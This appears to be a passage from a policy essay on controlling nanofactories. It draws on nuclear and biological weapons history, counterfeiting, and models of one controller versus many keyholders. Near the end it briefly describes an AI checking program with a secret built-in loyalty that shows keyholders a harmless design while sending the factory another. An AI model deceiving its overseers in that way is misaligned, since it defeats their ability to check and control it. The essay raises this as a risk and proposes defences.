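Societies can tolerate this because a forged note does little harm and other defences exist. Cashiers feel the paper and look for the hologram. Many colour laser printers also add a faint pattern of yellow dots that encodes the machine's serial number, which can help police trace a page. In 2024 the European Central Bank counted about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes. A similar rate of failure would be intolerable in a machine that could make a pandemic virus or an unrestricted copy of itself.

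### What lets a refusal hold

| | Benchtop DNA synthesizer | Desktop 3D printer | Colour copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A few specialist firms | Many firms, and hobbyists at home | A few large firms |
| Connection | A check on each job, under the 2026 policy | Optional | None needed |
| Supplies | Often available only from the maker | Ordinary plastic from anyone | Ordinary paper and toner |
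| What it must refuse | Sequences on a long list that changes | Any part of a gun, in any shape | Notes that carry a known mark |

The other conditions seem to depend on there being few manufacturers. A government can give orders to five companies and check whether they obeyed, but it cannot do this with everyone who owns a soldering iron. Individuals could build RepRap printers from the start, and no filter is likely to limit production to a few companies again.

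A short, clear list of forbidden products comes next. Photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes show how much such a list can do by itself. When a forbidden product is easy to recognise, even a cheap offline machine can refuse to make it. Dangerous DNA is harder to recognise, so the screener needs regular updates and people to review doubtful cases, which makes a network connection worthwhile. The connection also lets the machine alert someone when it refuses an order, which an offline machine cannot do.

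Special supplies are mostly useful after a machine has been sold. They let the maker cut off a customer it should never have sold to, or a stranger who has since acquired the machine. The artificial vitamin relies on the same idea. This control fails if someone else starts selling the supplies.

The first nanofactories could have three of these features. Few organisations would know how to build one, and its designers could require permission for every job and make it depend on a part that only they sell. The difficulty would be listing what it must refuse to make, because a machine that can make almost anything can make endless kinds of weapons, most of which would carry no mark and resemble no earlier weapon. In this respect a nanofactory is much more like a 3D printer than a copier or a DNA synthesizer. Phoenix and Treder's approved library avoids the problem by limiting the factory to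 designs that someone has examined. The examples here suggest that they were right to choose it, but printer owners rebelled over a software update, and nanofactory owners might not put up with an approved library for long.

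## How long restricted access lasts before others build their own

An owner who resents being limited to the approved library could look for a nanofactory without that limit, and so could a government that nobody will sell one to. Licences, treaties and built-in limits don't bind a machine that an outsider builds independently. Restrictions are therefore useful only until outsiders can build their own, so it matters a great deal whether that takes three years or fifty.

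### Two ways to slow rivals down

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested that the leading force, the first organisation to develop assemblers, could destroy the records of how it made the first ones. Building an assembler without already having one would probably take a long series of intermediate tools. Once assemblers could build other assemblers, the makers of those tools would no longer need them and could discard them with little loss. Drexler expected this to delay others but not to stop them for good.

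According to Reynolds, Drexler at first kept quiet about molecular nanotechnology because he feared the dangers, then realised that other people could have the same idea. He later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier. Reynolds also describes a scientist who left the American atomic programme in 1948 and continued doing weapons calculations in his own laboratory. In 1953 he asked the government for a safe to keep them in, because he was certain they would count as highly secret. Destroying the government's files would not have stopped him, although his work on the wartime bomb had given him a head start.

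Phoenix and Treder hoped to prevent black markets and rival projects by making restricted nanofactories widely available. A hospital or car company that can already get what it needs has little reason to pay for a secret project. Jacobstein similarly warns that people will ignore guidelines they find too restrictive.

Suppose that k independent projects are under way and that each has a probability p of succeeding in a given year. The chance that none has succeeded after t years is

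(1 − p)^(kt)

If five projects each have a 4% chance of success per year, the restriction has a 13% chance of lasting ten years. If destroying the records halved each project's chance of success, this would rise to 36%. If a wide release instead persuaded four of the five projects to stop, it would rise to 66%.

But a wide release would also give the remaining projects a machine to study. If that doubled each one's chance of success to 8% a year, the restriction would have a 43% chance of surviving with one project left and an 8% chance with three. Phoenix and Treder's advice is therefore good only if most would-be rivals want ordinary products rather than weapons.

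### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. The Americans had tried to lengthen the gap by buying up the raw material. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb programme, claimed that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018).

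The Soviet atomic project was short of uranium at first. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would get its supply. A Soviet team had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, a find that by one account saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

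American analysts believed in a uranium shortage for too long. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and repeated this forecast five days before the 1949 test. It had good evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, had revealed that the plant was producing 30 tons of purified calcium a month for the Soviet Union, while the entire United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons could produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Russians did not have the ore.

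Spies also shortened the monopoly. Historians had long known of three inside the American project and identified a fourth only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The most useful was probably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. A 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission as saying that Fuchs sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Holloway's estimate, in a Carnegie Corporation of New York publication (1995), is "months or even years".

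The history of the plutonium bomb suggests that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union more than a few months. The simplest kind of atomic bomb fires one piece of nuclear material into another. The Americans planned to use this method with plutonium until 1944, when they had enough plutonium to find that it would not work. They then needed about a year to develop implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about both the problem and the solution before it had any plutonium to test. Without him, Soviet physicists might have discovered the problem only when their reactor produced plutonium, and started on implosion only then. So without espionage, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

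Stolen information mattered less to Stalin than a successful demonstration. A British report saying that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. Even in May 1945, the head of the Soviet bomb project was asking for only about 400 more people at his laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. A government that saw somebody else's nanofactory working might react the same way, even if it did not know how to build one. Hiding the factory's existence would delay rivals longer than hiding how to build it, but its owners could not sell many products while keeping it secret.

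### Skill that nobody can write down

The Soviet Union still needed four years and a whole new industry to build the bomb after it had the American design. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, attributes part of such delays to tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully explain. Physicists had underestimated how much of this skill they would need. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, according to The Independent, but the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff.

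Dennis's best example is the second weapons laboratory that the US government opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Pakistan may have had a similar experience. According to news reports, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but Dennis thinks this barely sped up its programme.

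Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes another Livermore project. In the 1960s the laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and by 1967 they had a credible design. The project is sometimes taken as evidence that skill is no barrier, but the physicists never had to machine the plutonium or cast the explosives, which is where Dennis would expect beginners to struggle. He concludes that lack of skill slows a weapons programme but does not stop it.

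MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if weapons designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would partly have to reinvent them. This is the best support for Drexler's plan to hide the route. The United States has lost such knowledge by accident. In the 1980s it made a secret warhead material known as Fogbank and kept few records of the process. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone, and their successors spent years and tens of millions of dollars relearning how to make it.

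They did succeed, though, and knowing that the material could be made must have helped. Steury calls the same certainty an incalculable advantage for the Soviet bomb project. Even if a leading force destroyed its records, its rivals would keep that advantage.

Skill also stops being a barrier once somebody builds it into a machine. In the early days of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with what Dennis calls "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. A nanofactory would likewise contain nearly all the skill needed to make another. Lack of skill would therefore delay a rival who started from scratch, but not one who stole or bought an unrestricted machine.

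### Kennedy's forecast

The number of nuclear powers rose from four in 1963 to six in 1975, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but called it peaceful. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy had said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear powers today, with about 12,187 warheads between them.

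Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty, so he had reason to stress the danger, and he was describing what might happen if such efforts failed. Still, many more than nine countries could have built a bomb by now. Scarce materials and expensive plants held back poorer countries. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also made it riskier to divert material from a civilian programme.

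Some countries have no nuclear weapons because their governments decided they were better off without them. Germany and Japan have the money and skill to build a bomb, but they rely on an American promise to defend them. Sweden did serious weapons research and gave it up in the 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These governments could change their minds. According to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*, the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said this year that influential people, including some world leaders, were advocating nuclear weapons.

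The Non-Proliferation Treaty also provides a rough test of Phoenix and Treder's idea. It offers countries that give up nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power, much as a restricted nanofactory would offer cheap goods to people who followed the rules. Most members have kept their commitment. But India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Sharing civilian nuclear technology seems to have satisfied most countries but helped a few build weapons.

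### The Khan network

In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which based its enrichment programme on them. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network lasted until late 2003, when Western officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television a few months later.

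Export controls failed for well over a decade partly because the network rarely needed to buy anything obviously meant for a bomb. It ordered parts from ordinary engineering firms, including one in Malaysia, and sent them through Dubai. A single centrifuge component can pass for part of a harmless machine, and some suppliers may not have known what they were making.

Libya was supposed to receive a complete system for enriching uranium, but it had not enriched any significant amount when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used the equipment, so lack of skill still protected other countries after the controls on supply had failed.

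A smuggler with an unrestricted nanofactory could avoid this difficulty by selling a working copy, which the customer would only have to run.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

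The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for the treaty's official documents. From 1973 it expanded its weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually involved tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

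Jacobstein writes that countries were violating the treaty "on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". He is right about the scale, but "violating" is slightly unfair because the treaty did not take effect until 1975.

The Soviet germ programme was easier to hide than the bomb project because a germ factory looks much like a vaccine factory and buys similar supplies. Assembler research would be at least as easy to hide. Reynolds expects it to need distinctive equipment only once it is too late for a ban to work. The Americans discovered the 1949 Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust from the air, although the National Security Archive notes that they did not yet have a comprehensive detection system. A first working assembler would leave no such trace, and there might not even be a test to detect.

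Inspections would help, but inspectors have to know what to look for. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium with calutrons, which the Americans had used in the Second World War. Dennis says that intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they did not expect anyone to repeat such an old method. Inspectors who knew only the leading force's route to the assembler could similarly misjudge a rival who took a different one.

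Jacobstein is more hopeful. He thinks treaties may become easier to verify when inspectors have better technology than the people they inspect, and he expects nanotechnology to provide much better sensors. That would favour whoever was ahead until the others caught up.

### Which delays would remain

| Cause of delay | Nuclear weapons | Building an assembler from scratch | Copying an unrestricted assembler |
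|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Strong, though the Soviet Union found its own uranium | Very weak, because carbon is everywhere | Very weak |
| Large, visible plants | Fairly strong | Weak until late in the project | Very weak |
| Tacit skill | Adds years | Probably the strongest | Almost none |
| Incentives not to build | Strong for most countries | Weaker, because the machine also makes useful goods | Weaker still, because a copy costs so little |

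The two right-hand columns show why theft is the greatest danger. Stealing the American bomb design saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year or two, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Stealing an unrestricted nanofactory would save a rival almost all the work. The people who build the first one would need at least as much vetting as anyone who later operates it, but vetting can fail, as it did when Fuchs passed his security checks.

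It is harder to estimate how long a rival would take from scratch. Nobody has built an assembler in the forty years since *Engines of Creation*, which suggests that learning to build one is very hard. But few governments have tried seriously, and more probably would after seeing a working assembler. If no machine leaked, a gap of ten years or more seems possible, though given the Soviet example, it would be unwise to rely on it.

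Relinquishment would benefit most from the skill barrier, because while nobody has an assembler, there is none to steal and no demonstration to alarm other governments. But the Soviet germ programme shows that a ban without inspection can fail for twenty years before anyone can prove it. Drexler objected that only universal policing could enforce a ban, and his objection is stronger for a technology with so few visible signs.

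A single public authority would have to give governments reasons not to build their own machines, because it could not protect its monopoly by owning the mines, as the Baruch Plan intended to do with uranium. The nuclear record suggests that security guarantees would matter at least as much as cheap goods. Supporters of built-in limits have a similar interest in keeping customers satisfied, but they would also have to make sure that people could not learn to build an unrestricted factory by studying a restricted one.

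People who rely on defences need them ready before a rival builds an assembler. The CIA expected the American nuclear monopoly to end about eight years after the first American test, but it ended after four. Defenders who think they have eight years would be wise to plan for four.

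## Whether one controller is a greater danger than many

While a restriction on assemblers lasts, whoever enforces it decides what everyone else can make. Several of the writers who worry most about assemblers think that concentrating this power in one person, firm or government could be as catastrophic as leaving the machines unguarded.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that a government with assemblers and advanced AI might no longer need its people. Most people are useful to their government because they make, move or grow things, fight, or raise children who will do the same. Assemblers could replace them in making things, and advanced AI could replace engineers, administrators and soldiers. The government could then prosper while neglecting its people or even killing them. Totalitarian governments killed millions of their own citizens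 in the twentieth century, when they still needed workers. Drexler thought much would depend on whether a state exists to serve its people or they exist to serve the state.

People restrain their rulers partly by refusing to cooperate. In 1980 striking shipyard workers forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. In August 1991 the hardliners who had seized power in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building. A ruler with automated factories and robot soldiers would have had less to fear from such refusals.

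Oil gives a partial test, because a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, using data from much longer periods. Norway was a stable democracy when it found its oil and has remained one. Oil states still need soldiers, so they are a mild version of what Drexler feared, but their history suggests that the danger is greatest where institutions are already weak when the machines arrive.

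Gubrud similarly wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that undemocratic states might deport, kill or confine their "surplus" populations. He expected democracies to decide through ordinary politics how to support people who had lost their wages, but he feared that insecurity would help demagogues.

### How one government could get ahead of everyone else

Drexler's plan requires a great deal of concentrated power, because it relies on the leading force to stop its rivals from catching up. He hoped that cooperating democracies would lead. But no rival could restrain an organisation strong enough to stop them all, so only its internal checks would limit what it did.

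Phoenix and Treder explained how a race could produce such a winner in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They gave several reasons why the Cold War's nuclear stalemate might not repeat itself:

- The Cold War had two main players, and many countries could join a race to build weapons with nanofactories.
- Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to track. A "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum.
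- Countries that made everything at home would trade less, and so lose a reason to keep the peace.
- A victor could rebuild quickly, and robots could do much of the fighting, so starting a war would cost less.

If everyone expected the first government with a nanofactory to attack at once, a government that had one and had not been attacked could conclude that it was first. Knowing that its lead might not last, it would have a strong reason to attack. Phoenix and Treder thought a lead of a few months could be decisive, and that the struggle might end with a global dictator if not in a terminal war.

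Treder and Phoenix judged war and dictatorship the two greatest dangers of molecular manufacturing, and warned that attempts to prevent one could bring about the other. Although they wanted a global administration, their conference abstract *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers that might make international regulation necessary.

They knew that their reasoning depends on what governments believe. They asked others to scrutinise the claim that an arms race would be unstable, because the claim, if wrong but plausible, could itself provoke a needless attack. Their forecasts are also somewhat less credible because they thought nanofactories might arrive before 2020.

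Gubrud doubted that anyone would gain a decisive lead. Developing assemblers sooner costs more, so even a huge budget would buy a lead of a few years at most. The leading country's rivals would still have nuclear weapons during those years, and he doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal. Elected leaders would also be reluctant to start an unprovoked war against a major power. This is a good argument that a democracy would not attempt a quick conquest, but it is less reassuring about a dictator, or about a leader who could pull ahead without fighting.

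### Outgrowing the world

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, examined that possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The paper asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and robots that can do the physical work. Output could then pay for more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output.

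Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of the total. The essay argues that growth might instead keep speeding up as an economy gets larger, along a curve such as

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one trading bloc begins with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only 2.5 times, and the first bloc's share is 86%. When the first has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so real growth would have to leave the curve at some point.

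If everyone else can trade among themselves, the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, but Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise its share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The more serious objection is that followers can copy the leader's technology, since taking apart somebody else's robot is easier than inventing one. To stay ahead, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort, which would be more likely if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, or if an alliance wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind.

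This argument fits nanofactories imperfectly. The time a nanofactory takes to copy itself depends on its design, so an owner with a million of them has the same doubling time as an owner with ten. A large economy would grow faster than a small one only if its size let it improve the design faster. Copying by rivals is also a greater problem for the leader, because a single smuggled, unrestricted factory would give them nearly the whole technology. A government determined to keep its lead would therefore have to search for smuggled factories in many places, including other countries.

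Other recent work makes it seem more plausible that industry could grow rapidly even without assemblers. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that competition would make it hard for any country to choose slow growth. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes a sequence that begins with AI directing human workers, continues with self-replicating robots, and ends with atomically precise manufacturing. It also considers whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race. If so, the leading force might not be the cooperating democracies that Drexler hoped for.

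### How long a world dictatorship could last

In another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century fell. He defined them by their aim of remaking human behaviour, which required terror on a huge scale. By his figures, they killed more than 100 million civilians, but the worst of them did not last long.

Caplan argued that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended partly through luck. Nazi Germany fell because other countries conquered it, and Hitler faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes were secure even while millions starved. Their successors changed both countries. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping allowed markets, and Gorbachev's modest reforms got out of control.

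Caplan thought these successors had lost faith mainly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could cut its officials off from foreigners, but it would then stop learning from abroad and eventually fall behind its neighbours. A world government would not have this problem, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with and no foreign army could take advantage if it stagnated.

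He also thought totalitarian rulers would handle other catastrophes badly, because frightened people do not report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. People might similarly delay telling a sole controller of assemblers that one of its factories was missing.

Caplan acknowledged that he had very few cases, and that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counts as only one case. Still, a monopoly on assemblers would remove the cause of failure in the German case, and if it covered the world, it would weaken the cause in the other two. If an oppressive regime has a chance r of falling in any given year, it lasts 1/r years on average. At 2% a year that is fifty years, and at 0.1% it is a thousand.

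### The case for one accountable controller

The opposing case is that a single controller is easier to watch. Everyone knows where it is, journalists and courts can concentrate on it, and it cannot blame a failure on somebody else. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants thought one uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. If 100,000 private holders of assemblers needed only three inspectors each, the total would be 300,000, more than a hundred times the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

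Phoenix and Treder feared dictatorship, but they gave another reason to worry about having many controllers. They warned that the products of a nanofactory could let individuals, companies and governments kill everyone who lacked protection. They thought the chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane was "not small", and they considered an accidental release a considerable risk too. They concluded that unless adequate defences exist, the number of actors trying to get these weapons "must be minimized".

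Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs a similar choice between one AI developer and several. A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, and it would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it might also attract more determined thieves and provoke China to speed up. Few outsiders would have the skill to expose its wrongdoing, and it would work more closely with the government, which would remove another independent centre of power. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good because of the risk of power concentration, though it called the question very uncertain.

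That study compares one project with perhaps three or four, so it offers little evidence about thousands of holders. Its most useful point for assemblers is that a company with competitors has to sell its products widely or lose business, while a monopoly whose safeguards require it to do the same can change them without losing customers.

Watching a controller achieves little unless somebody can act on what they see. Voters, strikers, soldiers and foreign governments have usually done this, but a controller with assemblers would depend less on all of them. The case for a single controller is therefore strongest at the start, while other people can still take its machines away.

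### Comparing one controller with thousands of holders

Suppose that a sole controller has a 10% chance of turning oppressive over a century, and that each of n separate holders has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe over the same century. If the holders are independent, the two risks are equal when

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.1

which gives n = ln 0.9 / ln 0.999999, or about 105,000 holders.

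This argument for many holders depends on each of them being extremely reliable. If the one-in-a-million chance applies to each year instead of the whole century, the number of holders who together match the sole controller's 10% risk falls to about 1,050. The safety record of American pathogen laboratories can rule out only rates much higher than one attack per 63,000 person-years, and at that rate 66 holders would carry the same 10% risk over a century. The 10% for the sole controller has no better evidence behind it. With the original one-in-a-million chance per century, it would take about 10,000 holders to match a sole controller's risk of 1%, and about 693,000 to match a risk of 50%.

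Equally likely outcomes can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an oppressive world government would kill 100 million people, roughly Caplan's figure for all the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century. A 10% chance of this means 10 million expected deaths. The table shows how many holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance of misuse over the century, would produce the same number of expected deaths.

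| Deaths from one holder's misuse | Number of holders with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million |
| 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 |

Whether one controller is more dangerous than many depends heavily on defences. If other holders can contain an attack, millions of people could have the machines before the expected deaths matched those from a sole controller. If one attack could kill nearly everyone, even a hundred holders might be too many, whereas a sole controller's dictatorship would at least leave survivors who might one day overthrow it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports strong control mainly for this reason.

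Counting deaths probably understates the harm of a dictatorship, because it leaves out the lives of the people who survive under it. A regime that kept billions of people in fear for a thousand years would be far worse than the same regime lasting fifty, even if neither killed anyone after the first decade. People who give great weight to future generations will therefore tend to fear a permanent regime more than an attack the world could recover from. They will fear extinction at least as much as a permanent regime.

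Control could also be divided among a few governments, a middle position between one controller and thousands. Suppose ten governments each control the machines on their own territory, and each has an independent 10% chance of turning oppressive over the century. The chance that at least one does is 65%, but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If only some did, their people would suffer terribly, but some could escape, and the rulers' successors could see that people elsewhere lived better.

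Ten armed governments could also fight one another. Phoenix and Treder left open whether attack or defence would be easier with nano-built weapons. They thought that if defence is easier, several powers could coexist even if some were unreliable. If attack is much easier, governments would be strongly tempted to keep power unequal.

### Presidential authority over nuclear weapons

The United States already gives one person control of weapons that could kill hundreds of millions. Presidential control began as a restraint on the generals. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the armed forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on 19 August 1945. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how President Truman told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval.

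In 1948, the US National Security Council adopted a policy that the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, this power rests largely on policy tradition, though officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The president may ask for advice, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says that the advisers must then transmit the order and carry it out. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but they would have only minutes to decide whether an order is lawful.

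The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this authority. Drawing on a Defense Department handbook, it states that the systems are meant to let the president authorise nuclear weapons in a crisis and to prevent anyone from using them without authority or by accident. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that past reforms tried to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. The two-person rule, for instance, applies to a missile crew but not to the president.

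When a president alone can order a nuclear launch, the system depends on the character of whoever holds the office. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House, though he had no legal power to veto a launch. In January 2026, when the *New York Times* asked President Trump whether anything limited his global powers, he named his own morality. Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* argues that the same is true of his power to use nuclear weapons against Iran.

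No US president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, which is reassuring, but 81 years is a short record. Even if the chance of a reckless launch had been nearly 4% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Presidents are also constrained by elections, a two-term limit and other countries with nuclear weapons. A sole controller of assemblers might face none of these constraints, so its record may be worse.

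The best argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2021) explains that short timelines and prepared plans let a president launch before most of the attacking warheads explode. There would be little time to consult a committee. This argument does not apply to a first strike, because nobody is attacking yet, and some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a first strike.

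The same distinction would help with assemblers. A defence against replicators that double every 1,000 seconds might have only 24 minutes to find each one, so people would have to approve its responses in advance. There would usually be time for several people to examine a new vaccine, engine or missile design.

### Approval by several keyholders

Suppose that a dangerous job needs approval from any three of five keyholders, and that each has a probability p of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that at least three are corrupt is

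10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 5%, this probability is about 0.12%. A single keyholder of the same character would be corrupt 5% of the time, so sharing the decision makes misuse about forty times less likely without finding better people. The same method applies to dividing the keys that sign nanofactory designs.

More keys also make it easier to block a legitimate job. Keyholders fall ill, lose their keys, misunderstand a design or refuse out of spite. The table is based on the assumption that each keyholder has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of failing to approve a job they should.

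| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the machine | Chance of blocking a legitimate job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders is a reasonable compromise for most jobs. For something like a self-replicating weapon, requiring four is worth the 8% chance of wrongly refusing, because it makes misuse another forty times less likely. Stopping a machine should usually take fewer approvals than starting one, since a wrongful halt does less harm. But if one keyholder could stop all production, there would be a 23% chance of having a corrupt keyholder who could hold everyone to ransom. Requiring two would cut this to 2.3%.

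These figures hold only if the keyholders are independent. Suppose each still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, but 2% of the time a single cause, such as an order from their government, corrupts all five. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.12% to about 2%. If one leader chooses all five for their loyalty, the arrangement may be no safer than letting that leader decide alone.

In 2018, the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed that before a nuclear first strike, the defence secretary should certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. This would slow down a president who acted on impulse. But it would do less to restrain one who had planned ahead, because the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them.

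Different bodies, such as a legislature, a court, a scientific academy and foreign governments, could appoint the keyholders instead. Long, staggered terms would also help. If one seat came up every two years, a new leader who controlled every appointment would need between four and six years to fill three seats. Keyholders from rival countries would be harder to corrupt as a group, but they would be more likely to block one another's legitimate projects, as the great powers do with their vetoes at the United Nations.

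Software could make the keyholders less independent than they look. Nobody can read a design with billions of parts unaided, so all five would probably rely on the same program to work out what a product does. Forethought worries that a sole AI developer could build in a secret loyalty to one person without anyone noticing. A checking program with such a loyalty could show five honest keyholders a harmless design and send the factory a different one. Using separately written programs would be a partial remedy. On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran the same flight software and a fifth ran a backup written by a different company, so one programming error was less likely to disable them all.

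The keys are also useless if somebody can run the machine without them. Whoever guards the factory might be able to bypass its controls, and Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. Keyholders would therefore need some physical means of controlling the machine, such as separate custody of parts or supplies it cannot make.

A system of this kind already protects part of the internet. The master key that helps computers verify website addresses belongs to ICANN, the organisation that manages domain names. At each of its two secure sites, at least three of seven keyholders from around the world must normally take part before staff can use the key. Both sites are in the United States, so the keyholders could not prevent the American government from seizing the equipment. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a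 signing by several days. Two months later the pandemic had stopped most travel, and some keyholders sent ICANN's own staff the keys to their deposit boxes so that the next signing could go ahead.
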